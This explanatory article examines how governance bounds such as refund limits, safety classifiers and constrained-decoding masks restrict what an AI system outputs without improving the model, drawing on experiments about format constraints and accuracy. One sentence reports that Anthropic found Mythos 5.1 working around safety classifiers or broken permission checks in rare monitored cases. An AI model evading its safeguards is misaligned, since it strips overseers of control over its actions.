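# Does governance limit what an AI model may do without making it more capable?

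## What capability, authority and output space mean

In AI engineering, governance means the rules and checks around a model that determine which of its outputs a person may read, a program may accept or another system may act on. Examples include a filter that blocks answers about weapons, a spending limit on a purchasing agent, a rule that every reply must fit a fixed form, and a requirement for a manager's signature before money moves. The word also has a wider use, for laws, regulators and public institutions. *The Two Boundaries* (2026), an analysis of how engineers can control the actions of AI systems, calls accountability, legitimacy and democratic participation essential but leaves them out because it covers only the enforcement mechanism. The narrower sense matters in practice because when a product stops making some mistake, the company may have installed a better model or put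 the same model behind a stricter check, and the two can look alike from outside.

### The model and the system around it

A language model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights. Training determines the weights, and ordinary use does not change them. For a given text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word), and software picks one token at a time until the output is complete. The system is everything a customer deals with: the weights, standing instructions, databases, tools, filters, permission checks and any person who reviews the result.

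Capability is what a model can do, measured by how often it produces right answers or effective actions on a class of tasks. Authority is what a system is permitted to do or decide, regardless of what it is able to do. A bound is any mechanism outside the model's weights that removes outputs or actions from what the system can deliver. The output space is the set of outputs the system can still deliver with all bounds in place. A separate program that intercepts dangerous requests is a bound, but training a model to refuse them is not, because training changes the weights.

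Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two products that share one set of weights, illustrate the difference between a model and a system. When Anthropic launched them in June 2026, it described them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. In Fable 5, the version for general use, separate AI systems called classifiers check for requests in risky areas such as cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a classifier flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead of Fable 5. In Anthropic's early data, more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5.

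Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next versions, Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, confirms that the two share identical weights, and treats Mythos 5.1 as the version that reflects the model's underlying capabilities. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 technical tasks that a model carries out through a computer's command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. Each score has a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points, so the gap is only about twice its standard error, and the scores alone don't establish its cause. A footnote on the launch page, quoted in paddo's *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (2026), attributes the gap to tasks on which "earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". The task areas include computational biology, computer-aided design and formal proofs but, as paddo points out, not cybersecurity. The safeguards had interfered with harmless work and lowered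 the system's score without changing the weights. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) also describes the current pair as one underlying model.

### Producible, permitted and correct outputs

An online shop might use an AI model to handle refunds. The model reads a customer's message and order and proposes an amount, and a small program pays that amount unless it exceeds 100 dollars. If a customer writes that a 40-dollar item in an order arrived broken, the right refund is 40 dollars. The program would stop a proposed refund of 400 dollars, but it would pay one of 90 dollars, and the shop would lose 50 dollars.

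The producible set contains every output the model can generate, including refunds of 40, 90 and 400 dollars. The permitted set contains the outputs the rules allow, which here are all amounts up to 100 dollars. The correct set contains only the right amount for this customer, 40 dollars. The output space is the overlap of the producible and permitted sets. The shop determines the permitted set by writing the limit, but the limit doesn't change the other two sets. The producible set depends on the model's weights and the request, and the correct set depends on the order and the refund policy. If the shop lowered its limit to 50 dollars, the program would block the proposal of 90 dollars, but the model would be just as likely to make it, and the shop would still owe the customer 40 dollars.

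An output is valid if it satisfies the stated rule, and semantically correct if it is true or is what the task called for. The proposed refund of 90 dollars is valid but wrong. The limit can also block a correct answer, such as a 150-dollar refund for a broken item that cost 150 dollars. How closely validity matches correctness depends on the specification, the written statement of what counts as acceptable. The shop could adopt a stricter specification that caps each refund at the price of the item the customer reported, and a program with access to the order could then block the 90-dollar refund too. But it would still allow a 40-dollar refund to a customer whose item had arrived intact. Checking validity guarantees correctness only if the specification covers everything that makes an answer right, and for most tasks nobody has written such a specification.

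M is the producible set, A is the permitted set and C is the correct set. The right answers that the system can deliver are the members of M ∩ A ∩ C. If a stricter rule replaces A with a smaller subset A′, then M ∩ A′ ∩ C lies inside M ∩ A ∩ C, so the stricter rule can remove right answers but cannot add any. This holds for a single attempt by a single model. It does not cover a system that responds to a block by asking the model again, or by handing the request to a different model as Fable 5 does.

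Whether an output is in the set a model can produce is a crude measure of ability, because a language model typically assigns at least a tiny probability to nearly every string of tokens. A good model differs from a poor one in how much probability it assigns to correct outputs. Suppose that over 100 requests like the one above, the model proposes $40 in 70 cases, $90 in 20 and $400 in 10. The table shows the shop's results under different limits.

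| Limit on a refund | Payments made | Right payments | Share of payments that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 70 | 70% |
| 100 dollars | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| 50 dollars | 70 | 70 | 100% |
| 30 dollars | 0 | 0 | none made |

Every row uses the same model. Adding a limit of 50 dollars raises accuracy among the payments from 70% to 100%, but the number of customers who receive the right amount does not increase. Coverage, the share of requests to which the system delivers an answer, falls. The 50-dollar limit looks perfect only because every item in the example cost 40 dollars.

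*Effect-Transparent Governance for AI Workflow Architectures* (2026) proves a similar result for programs that call AI models from inside a layer of checks. When the checks succeed, the program gives the same observable results as it would without the layer. When a check fails, the program keeps running but never produces a result. The proof allows the model to return any response, and the checks don't assess functional correctness. The proof therefore gives good reason to think that such a layer can leave permitted work undisturbed, but it doesn't show that the work is good.

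### Where authority comes from

Authority comes from outside the model, so it can vary while the model stays the same. *ARC* (2026), a governance scheme for robots and other autonomous machines, treats capability as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its surroundings, meaning the regulations, the people it serves and the oversight in place. A robot that can run a warehouse unsupervised is not automatically permitted to work as independently in a care home. Software firms set similar limits internally. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), one organisation used autonomous agents to analyse and modernise old software but kept high-stakes decisions about system architecture with people.

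Access to a tool does not imply authority to use it. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a research agent that can construct a valid order to a stockbroker but has no authority to place orders. But a written exclusion removes nothing from the output space until some mechanism enforces it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes this point about written restrictions generally, noting that a system's technical access may exceed its authorization. If the shop only wrote "never refund more than 100 dollars" into the model's instructions, a proposed refund of 400 dollars would go straight to payment. Enforcement mechanisms can also fail. When Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company, it found the model working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, though these and related cases made up fewer than 0.01% of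 the completions it monitored.

Computer security has used this separation for half a century. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles for preventing unauthorized use of stored information. One of them, least privilege, is that every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (quoted in Levchenko's 2017 computer security course, *CSE 127*). Its main purpose was to limit the damage from an accident or error. Another, complete mediation, requires a check of authority at every access to every object, and runtime permission systems for AI agents apply the same idea to actions. Neither principle makes a program better at its job. Similarly, when 40 dollars is owed, the refund limit caps the overpayment at 60 dollars but does not change how often the model overpays.

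The word "capability" can mislead because older work on computer security uses it for a form of authority. Saltzer and Schroeder use it to mean an unforgeable ticket that proves its holder's right to use some object. A more recent usage falls between skill and authority. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025) applies the word to the actions a system can carry out with its tools, such as running code or searching the internet. In this sense, removing a tool removes a capability, even though the model is as skilled as before.

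### Two scales for one system

Organisations routinely separate ability from permission. An employee may be able to do a job alone and still need approval before starting it. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, July 2026) applies the same distinction to AI agents. All six authors work for the oil company ExxonMobil, and they wrote the framework for the company's own reviews of AI projects. It rates a system twice, once on Autonomous Capability Levels (C1 to C5) and once on Allowed Autonomy Levels (A1 to A5).

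| Level | Capability: what the system can do | Allowed autonomy: what the system may do | Human role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as recognising a pattern | Perform one bounded task each time a person calls it | Hands on |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help a person decide | Recommend, while people carry out every action | Instructions on |
| 3 | Plan, use tools and complete a task that a person defines | Act in several steps under supervision, with approval, reversibility or other mitigation | Eyes on |
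| 4 | Plan and complete open-ended work from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed constraints, with no approval of single steps | Mind on |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation independently | Make and execute decisions within policies that people set beforehand | Mind off |

Reviewers assess capability first, which limits the authority a system can receive: a C3 system can receive A3 at most. They then choose a level up to that limit based on the risk, how reversible the system's actions are, and how ready the organisation is to answer for failures. If the risk is still unacceptable at A1, the system needs a redesign before deployment.

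ExxonMobil applied the scales to two of its own systems. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. The reviewers rated it C4 because it breaks the goal "find and fix data gaps" into steps and assigns them to specialised agents, but the company runs it at A3 because an unsupervised repair could corrupt other data later in the process. The other system helps engineers review about 20,000 oil-field reports a year. The company rated it C3 and runs it at A2, where it only gives advice. Nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record or undo a wrong choice of equipment once it is down the well, whereas people can verify the data system's outputs and reverse its repairs. ExxonMobil could move the data system from A3 to A2 and back without reassessing its capability.

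That last feature puts the separation between capability and authority into practice, but it is a rule of the framework, not a finding. The company assigned the ratings itself, and Zheng and colleagues leave evaluation across a wider range of applications to future work. The capability scale ranks the kinds of work a system can take on rather than its accuracy, so a C4 system may still be wrong often. The scale also applies to the assembled system. Each specialised agent in the data system rates only C3, but the combination reaches C4. Engineers can therefore raise a system's level by adding tools and coordination without changing the model's weights. Adding a refund limit also leaves the weights unchanged, but it only takes outputs away.

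### What a bound could change

A bound might change the model, the system's results, or only which outputs get through. Changing the model would mean changing its weights so that correct outputs became more probable. In the shop, the model would then propose 40 dollars more often, before any check ran. Installing a bound cannot do this by itself, because the bound sits outside the weights; someone would also have to, for example, train the model on the proposals that passed. A bound can more easily improve the system's results while the weights stay the same. If the program returned a blocked proposal of 400 dollars to the model with an error message and the model then proposed 40, or if a clerk took over the case, more customers would get the right amount. If the bound changes only which outputs get through, the same 70 customers in 100 receive their 40 dollars, and the shop makes fewer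 wrong payments to the rest.

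## How masking tokens restricts what a model can write

The refund program described above waits for the model to finish a proposal, then pays or blocks the refund. Engineers can also apply a limit while the model is writing, by masking every token that would break the rule, which sets its probability to zero. This technique, constrained decoding, does not change the weights, so it is a bound like the refund limit. Unlike a block at the end, it also raises the probabilities of the remaining outputs. Some of those outputs may be right, so a model can give more right answers with a mask than without one.

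### Constrained decoding step by step

In ordinary generation, software picks each token using the probabilities the model computes. It may sample, drawing a token at random in proportion to those probabilities, or use greedy decoding, always taking the most likely token. It stops when it picks a special end token or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole output is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each computed from the text before that token.

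Constrained decoding adds a second program that keeps track of a rule. The rule is usually a grammar, which defines the well-formed strings of some language, or a schema, which lists the fields an output must have and the values each field may take. The shop, for instance, could require every proposal to look like `{"amount": 40}`, with a whole number from 0 to 100. (The braces and quotation marks belong to JSON, a text format that programs use to exchange data.) Geng, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *JSONSchemaBench*, tested six constrained decoding tools on about 10,000 real schemas and set out the basic loop:

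1. The tool updates its record of where the text stands in the grammar, for example inside a number or just after a field name.
2. It works out which tokens could come next without ruling out a valid ending.
3. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the tool sets the probability of every other token to zero. The list of permitted and forbidden tokens is the mask.
4. The tool divides the remaining probabilities by their sum so that they add up to 1 again. This is renormalisation.
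5. The software picks one of the remaining tokens. If it is the end token, the output is complete; otherwise the software appends it and the loop starts again.

Suppose the text so far is `{"amount": ` and each digit is a separate token. The model gives 0.50 to the digit 4, 0.40 to the digit 9 and 0.10 to the word "about". The amount must be a number, so the tool removes "about" and divides the other two probabilities by 0.90, which gives 0.56 and 0.44. Sometimes only one token is possible, such as a quotation mark around a field name. The tool Guidance fills in some of these tokens without waiting for the model. In several of the tests by Geng and colleagues, it produced output roughly twice as fast as the model did alone.

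The second step is the hard one. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) used an incremental parser, a program that takes the unfinished text and the grammar and returns the tokens that may follow. The parser has to look ahead, because a token can break no rule itself and still leave no valid way to finish. In *ChopChop*, Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give the example of a model that must write a sum of odd numbers with an even total and has so far written `1+2`. The model may not add a plus sign, because that would fix the even number 2 in the sum, but it may add another 2, because the text can still become `1+221`. Nagy and colleagues call the start of a text completable if some continuation makes the whole text satisfy the rule. The mask should permit exactly the tokens that keep the text completable.

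### Soundness and completeness

Constrained decoding is sound if every output it returns satisfies the rule. It is complete if every string that satisfies the rule has a nonzero probability of being returned. An unsound version of the shop's system might write 400, which is over the limit. An incomplete version might be unable to write 100 because someone coded the limit as "less than 100", so a customer owed exactly 100 dollars could never get the right refund.

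Checking the finished string is one way to ensure soundness. Nagy and colleagues include this check in their general algorithm, so it remains sound even if the program that judges unfinished text makes mistakes. A mask can also ensure soundness by itself. Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove in *Attention Meets Reachability* that, for grammars, every output that ends with the end token is valid if the mask keeps the text completable at every step and permits that token only when the text is already a valid string.

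That proof covers only outputs that reach the end token. A model can keep opening braces, each of them permitted, until it hits the length limit with none of them closed. Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, prevent this by permitting only tokens from which the model can still finish within the remaining length. The documentation for Structured Outputs, OpenAI's constrained output feature, lists two cases in which a reply may not match the schema. The token limit may cut the reply off, or the model may refuse on safety grounds, in which case the refusal arrives in a separate field.

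Completeness also needs a qualification, because many systems sample only from the few most likely tokens at each step and so could not return every valid output even without a mask. Nagy and colleagues therefore compare the masked system with the same system unmasked. They prove that if the mask never rules out a beginning that could still become a valid output, the masked system can return every valid output that the unmasked one can, with at least as high a probability, under two common sampling methods.

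Geng and colleagues say that a tool truly covers a schema if it permits all compliant outputs and rejects all others. Real tools fall short on both counts. Because a schema can have infinitely many compliant outputs, the researchers could check only those their test model wrote. The commercial tools they tested handled the fewest schemas but complied very reliably with those they accepted, which suggests that the vendors support only the features they can enforce. *DConstrain* (2026) audited XGrammar, a widely used open-source tool, and found 124 schemas for which XGrammar accepted a complete text that broke the schema. One schema in the audit requires a value to match exactly one of five types, including "integer" and "number", so whole numbers break it by matching both. The audit searched specifically for failures, so it doesn't show how often they occur in ordinary use.

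### Why a permitted right answer cannot become less likely

Renormalisation has a consequence that Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, worked out for a model that has finished its reasoning and is about to write its answer. Call the right answer Y* and suppose it consists of T tokens. Without a mask, the model writes it with probability

P(Y*) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where p_t is the probability of the t-th token given everything before it. With a mask, let Z_t be the total probability that the model gives to all the permitted tokens at step t. If Y* is itself permitted, each of its tokens survives the mask, and renormalisation divides p_t by Z_t. The masked probability is therefore

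P(Y*) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T) = P(Y*) / Z*,

where Z* is the product of the permitted probabilities along the path of the right answer. No Z_t can exceed 1, so Z* cannot either, and dividing by it cannot make the probability smaller. If the mask removes any token with a positive probability along that path, Z* is below 1 and the right answer becomes more likely. For a right answer with probability 0.18 and a path on which the permitted tokens hold 0.90 and then 0.50, Z* is 0.45 and the new probability is 0.40.

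The gain grows as the rule excludes more wrong continuations. In one test by Nguyen and colleagues, a model had to join the last letters of four names. It correctly listed the letters a, a, d and y in its reasoning but then answered "aaday". Under a rule that the answer must have exactly four letters, it wrote "aady". The correct letters came from the model's reasoning rather than the rule, and the mask prevented an error in copying them.

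The result depends on several assumptions. At every step, the model must give some permitted token a positive probability, or there is nothing to renormalise. The right answer must also be permitted, and an incomplete mask or a badly written schema can exclude it. The prompt, the expected format and the reasoning must be the same with and without the mask. Developers who add a schema often change the prompt as well, which the proof does not cover and which can affect accuracy more than the mask does. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) attributes to the prompt most of the accuracy that open-weight models lose under format requirements.

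Nguyen and colleagues state the result for sampling, but it also holds for greedy decoding. If every token of the right answer was already the most likely choice, it remains so after the mask removes some of the alternatives. Beam search, which extends several unfinished outputs in parallel and keeps the best, is less predictable. Nagy and colleagues point out that discarding one unfinished output can make room for another that the search would otherwise have dropped, which may change the final answer.

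The most important assumption is the definition of a right answer. Y* is a particular string in the required format, and Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer in any other form as wrong. Some models in their tests wrote the requested JSON but wrapped it in code-block marks. The researchers scored these outputs as failures, though they acknowledge that a reader could still extract the answer. This scoring is reasonable if the next program would crash on the extra marks, but it lowers the baseline with which they compare the mask.

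A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that without a mask, a model writes the right answer as a sentence with probability 0.80 and as JSON with probability 0.05, and a wrong answer as a sentence with probability 0.10 and as JSON with probability 0.05. If the mask permits only JSON, the right and wrong JSON answers each get probability 0.50. Accuracy then rises from 5% to 50% for a program that accepts only JSON, but falls from 85% to 50% for a person who accepts either form. The theorem describes only the program's accuracy, so the fall in the person's accuracy doesn't contradict it.

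Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, show something similar in a real model. They asked for x in the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81 and forced the reply into a single JSON field. The model would naturally have begun with ordinary words, so it gave the opening brace very little probability, but the mask forced it to begin that way. Each forced token then became part of the text from which the model computed the next one. In the answer field it wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, not x. The form also permitted the right answer, 14, but the forced opening had shifted the odds toward 27. When the model could write a free draft before filling in the form, it gave 14 a probability close to 1.

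### Wrong answers gain as well

The derivation does not depend on Y* being correct. Reddy and colleagues give the same formula for every valid string, in which its masked probability is its original probability divided by the permitted probabilities along its path. Masking therefore cannot make a wrong but valid answer less likely either. It redistributes the probability taken from invalid outputs among the valid ones, whether or not they are correct.

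On a harder request in the refund example, the model does worse than before. The customer is still owed 40 dollars, but the model proposes 40 with probability 0.30, 90 with probability 0.40 and 400 with probability 0.20, and it writes malformed text with probability 0.10. The rule permits well-formed amounts up to 100 dollars, so only 40 and 90 remain. Conditioning on permitted outputs divides each of their probabilities by their sum, 0.70, which gives 0.43 for the correct refund and 0.57 for the 90-dollar refund. The ratio between them is unchanged at three to four, so the most likely answer is still wrong.

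The next table compares this with a gate, a check that only blocks forbidden proposals, using the expected results over 100 such requests.

| Arrangement | Pays 40 dollars (right) | Pays 90 dollars | Pays 400 dollars | Pays nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| Gate that blocks | 30 | 40 | 0 | 30 |
| Conditioning on permitted outputs | 43 | 57 | 0 | 0 |

Under either limit, 43% of the payments are right. The gate leaves 30 customers without a payment, and a clerk could review their cases. Conditioning pays everyone, so 13 more customers get the right amount and 17 more get too much. Each wrong payment loses the shop 50 dollars, so it overpays 2,000 dollars with the gate and about 2,850 dollars with conditioning. A manager who counted only right refunds would see them rise from 30 to 43 and might think the model had improved, although the relative probabilities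 it gives to 90 and 40 have not changed.

A gate turns into conditioning if the system asks the model again after each block until a proposal passes. This is rejection sampling, and the outputs it accepts follow the model's own odds among permitted strings exactly. Here it would need about 1.4 attempts per request. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that nothing limits the number of attempts. If only one output in a million satisfied the rule, the system would need a million attempts on average. Masking produces a permitted output on the first pass, but it does not always preserve the model's odds.

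### How token masking can change the odds

A mask depends on whether a token can lead to a valid ending, but not on how likely the model is to reach one. Suppose a model starts its output with token A or token B, each with probability 0.5, and then reaches a valid ending with probability 0.1 after A and 0.9 after B. Without a mask, the probability of a valid output that starts with A is 0.05, and the probability of one that starts with B is 0.45. Whole-string conditioning divides both by their sum, 0.50, which gives 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B.

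Token masking leaves A and B at 0.5 each because both can lead to a valid ending. After A, the model would have gone wrong 90% of the time, but the mask blocks every invalid continuation. If there is one valid ending on each side, masking raises the probability of the A output from 0.05 to 0.50 and that of the B output from 0.45 to 0.50. Neither probability falls, as the theorem requires. But if B leads to the right answer, masking produces it only half the time, whereas rejection sampling would produce it 90% of the time.

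The distortion can be larger than this. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for strings of five binary digits in which any string starting with 0 must be all zeros. Seventeen strings satisfy the rule. A model that assigns equal probability to all strings should produce 00000 one time in 17. With a token mask, it produces 00000 half the time, because it chooses 0 as the first digit half the time and the mask then allows only zeros.

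Which outputs gain probability from masking can depend on how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, splits them. If each refund amount is a single token, masking removes 400 and the malformed text in one step and gives the same 0.43 and 0.57 as before. If the tokenizer splits amounts into digits, 40 and 400 both start with 4, so the first digit is 4 with probability 0.50 and 9 with probability 0.40. Masking the malformed text at this step raises these to 0.56 and 0.44. After "40", the model would have added another zero in two cases out of five, but the mask blocks it. All of 400's probability therefore passes to 40, the right answer, which becomes the most likely output at 0.56.

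This result is luck. If the model's excessive proposal had been 900 dollars instead of 400, the same mask would have moved its probability to 90 dollars, leaving the right refund with a probability of 0.33 and wrong answers with 0.67. The theorem would still hold, because 0.33 is above the 0.30 that the right refund had without a mask, but conditioning would give it 0.43.

In principle, the correction is simple. At each step, the software would multiply the probability of every permitted token by the chance that the model, left to itself from there on, would finish with a valid output. In the case of A and B, this turns equal odds into one to nine. Computing that chance exactly means adding up all possible continuations, which is not feasible, so researchers approximate it:

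- Özgü and colleagues trained a small model to estimate the chance from 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar. Its results were on average four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than those of plain masking, by a standard measure of distance between distributions, and it took at most 1.25 times as long.
- Dang and colleagues develop many unfinished outputs in parallel and repeatedly reweight them, a method known as sequential Monte Carlo.
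- *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) keeps the exactness of rejection sampling but saves attempts by ruling out beginnings that have already proved invalid.

All these methods are meant to recover the model's own odds among the permitted outputs. A perfect correction would therefore bring the digit-by-digit refund system back from 0.56 to 0.43, which matches the model's odds but is worse for the customer. Matching those odds more closely improves accuracy only where they already favour the right answer.

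### When no permitted answer is right

If the shop lowered its limit to 30 dollars, the rule would exclude the right refund. With a gate, as in the previous section, the shop would pay nobody, but with a mask the model still has to write an amount between 0 and 30 dollars. Suppose it had originally given 30 dollars a probability of 0.0003 and 20 dollars a probability of 0.0001, and that the other permitted amounts had negligible probability compared with these. Conditioning on the permitted amounts raises the two probabilities to about 0.75 and 0.25. The system would then propose 30 or 20 dollars almost every time, though the model had originally given both almost no probability, and every payment would be within the limit but wrong. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it assumes that the right answer is permitted.

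OpenAI describes this risk in its documentation for Structured Outputs. The model always tries to follow the schema, which can lead to invented content when the input is unrelated to it. The company advises developers to tell the model what to return then, such as empty values. Its schemas must mark every field as required, but a field may accept "null", meaning no value. OpenAI also says that structured outputs "can still contain mistakes". Developers can set a minimum and a maximum for a number, so the shop could put its 100-dollar limit in the schema, but a 90-dollar refund would still pass.

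*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) measured how often models invent an answer when a form does not allow an honest one. In one test, 13 models were given a social media post with counts of likes and replies but no reply text, and had to describe the public reaction. When asked for prose, GPT-5.5 made up a reaction in one of 40 trials. When asked to fill in a form with a required sentiment field, it made one up in all 40. When every field also accepted an answer such as "insufficient evidence", it never did. The model's weights were the same throughout, and only the permitted answers changed.

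In that test the request specified the form but no mask enforced it, so a model could still break the format. Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in all 40 trials and explained in prose why it could not fill in the fields honestly. A strict mask prevents this. When Usman used constrained decoding to enforce the form on five smaller open-weight models, the models invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. Permitting "insufficient evidence" or an empty value did not help. In 40 trials each, none of the five models used either option for the sentiment, the main themes or the quoted reaction, although two sometimes did for a less important field. A mask can allow an honest answer, but the model must still give that answer enough probability to choose it.

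Whether a model invents an answer also depends on the type of field. In a second test, GPT-5.5 had to summarise customer calls that nobody had transcribed. One required field offered a fixed list of moods, and the model invented a mood in all 20 trials. Another required a quotation from the customer but accepted any text, and the model never invented one, writing that no quotation was available.

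## What format constraints did to accuracy in experiments

In theory, a mask cannot make a permitted right answer less likely if everything else, including the prompt, stays the same. Yet in many experiments, models got fewer answers right when they had to use a set format than when they could answer freely. Since 2024, researchers have disagreed about whether the loss comes from the mask, the request for a format, or the way they scored the answers. Only the mask limits what the model can output, so any loss caused by the request is not the effect of a limit.

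### The 2024 finding and an early reply

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared free text with three ways of getting a structured answer. JSON mode, a setting offered by model vendors, forces the output to be valid JSON. A format instruction specifies a format without enforcing it. In the two-step method, the model answers in ordinary language, and a second request converts the answer into the format. The researchers tested five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B, on reasoning and classification.

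On the reasoning tests, accuracy generally fell as the restriction became tighter, and the two-step method did nearly as well as free text. On classification tests, however, JSON mode often did not reduce accuracy, and it clearly helped Gemini 1.5 Flash choose among 49 possible diagnoses for a patient.

Part of the loss in reasoning accuracy came from the order of the output fields. When GPT-3.5 Turbo had to join the last letters of several names in JSON mode, it put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it gave its answer before writing out any reasoning.

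Kurt, in *Say What You Mean*, objected that the comparison used different prompts for free and structured answers. One JSON-mode prompt included an instruction to use "the tool" but didn't describe a tool or mention JSON. Kurt reran the last-letter test on Llama 3 8B with one prompt for both conditions and got 73% accuracy without a constraint and 77% with one. Accuracy on two other reasoning tests was one and three points higher with the constraint. Kurt works for .txt, which develops structured generation and so has an interest in the result, but the company published the code.

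Kurt also used three methods to rescore the same set of free-text answers recorded by Tam and colleagues. A strict text pattern found the right answer in 35% of them, a second language model in 57%, and a looser pattern in 61%. That 26-point gap is wider than most of the effects in dispute.

### Separating the prompt from the mask

Lee and colleagues measured the two possible causes separately. Each model answered the same questions in free text, then with a prompt that asked for a format, and then with the same prompt plus a mask. The formats were JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Six of the ten models were open-weight, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four were commercial. The reasoning tests covered competition mathematics, graduate-level science and logic puzzles. A right answer counted even if its format was broken.

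The open-weight models averaged 61.5% accuracy in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Format constraints had a statistically significant effect in 39 of the 72 combinations of open-weight model, test and format, and in 36 of those the prompt alone was enough to produce it. Three newer commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost no accuracy on average when the prompt asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost about five points.

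One result was far from the average. With a mask for XML, GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy in competition mathematics fell by 59 points, although a mask for JSON did not lower it. Instead of calculating, the model filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." With the same XML prompt and mask, GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% and GPT-5.4 nano 29.5%. Lee and colleagues suspect that the newer model's training in structured output concentrated on JSON and did not carry over to other formats.

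Other exceptions went the opposite way. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano solved more logic puzzles when the prompt asked for a format, apparently because they worked through the clues more reliably with a template. Olmo 3.1 32B also improved, but because a required reasoning field stopped it from guessing with no working, as it had in 16% of its free-form answers.

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, made the same three-way comparison on 200 school mathematics problems and found the opposite split. Llama 3.1 8B scored 83.9% in free text, 80.5% when asked for JSON and 55.2% when a mask enforced it, so the mask accounted for 25.3 of the 28.7 points lost. Both studies included Qwen3-8B. On the competition problems used by Lee and colleagues, it lost about 9 points when asked for JSON and another 6.5 when a mask enforced it. On Verma's easier problems, it gained 4 points when asked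 for JSON and then lost 1 under the mask. The finding that the prompt causes most of the loss therefore holds for the models and tests in Lee and colleagues' study, but not in general.

### Three kinds of constraint under the same prompt

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format fixed and changed only the mask. Ten open-weight models with 1.7 to 27 billion parameters attempted the problems, and an eleventh extracted answers from their text. The researchers distinguished three kinds of constraint. A format constraint fixes the shape of the output but allows any text as the answer. A validity constraint also enforces something known about the answer, such as that it has exactly four letters. A reasoning constraint fixes part of the working.

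The table gives accuracy on the last-letter test for four of the models, each of which reasoned freely before writing its answer as JSON.

| Model | No mask | Format constraint | Format and validity constraints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.6% | 53.6% | 71.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42.5% | 42.6% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 50.1% | 63.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 93.9% | 94.7% | 95.7% |

The format constraint changed accuracy by 1.2 points or less for nine of the ten models. The exception was Qwen3.5-2B, which often failed to produce readable JSON without the constraint. Adding the validity constraint then raised accuracy by another 1 to 17.4 points, with the strongest model gaining the least.

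Some of these gains depend on the strict scoring described earlier. One model produced the right letters but put spaces between them, as "H E N E", and the validity constraint only made this answer machine-readable. In other cases the mask prevented a real copying error, as with "aaday".

The reasoning constraint forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". On school mathematics, it changed accuracy by between −0.3 and +2.5 points. On problems from the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, three models gained 1 to 2.5 points and Qwen3.5-4B lost 6.6. Scores on that test varied by two to six points between runs, so the small gains may be due to chance. A rule about how a model reasons helps only if it suits the model and the problem, which the rule's author usually can't know in advance.

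### More valid outputs and more wrong ones

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found that enforcing a schema caused large accuracy losses in models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. Ray compared requesting JSON in the prompt with enforcing it through a mask. The main suite covered three models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters and 1,000 problems in arithmetic, logic and similar tasks. Another run used a model with 3 billion parameters, and a third tested one of the small models on calendar bookings.

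| Test | JSON | Valid | Right answer | Wrong but valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main suite | Requested | 61.5% | 19.7% | 49.5% |
| Main suite | Enforced | 100.0% | 11.0% | 88.9% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | Requested | 82.6% | 39.0% | 43.6% |
| 3-billion-parameter model | Enforced | 98.9% | 23.7% | 75.2% |
| Calendar | Requested | 100.0% | 91.5% | 8.5% |
| Calendar | Enforced | 100.0% | 48.0% | 52.0% |

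The wrong-but-valid rate is the share of all outputs that satisfy the schema but contain a wrong answer. It matters because the next program rejects a malformed output, so the system can try again or call a person, but it accepts a well-formed wrong answer. An engineer who watched only validity in the main suite would have seen it rise from 61.5% to 100% and concluded that the system had improved.

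The rate of valid but wrong outputs can rise without the model getting worse. On true-or-false logic questions, two thirds of the outputs were malformed when the prompt requested JSON but the schema was not enforced. Enforcing it raised the share of outputs that were both valid and right from 27.2% to 33.3%, and raised the share that were valid but wrong by 60.5 percentage points. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer.

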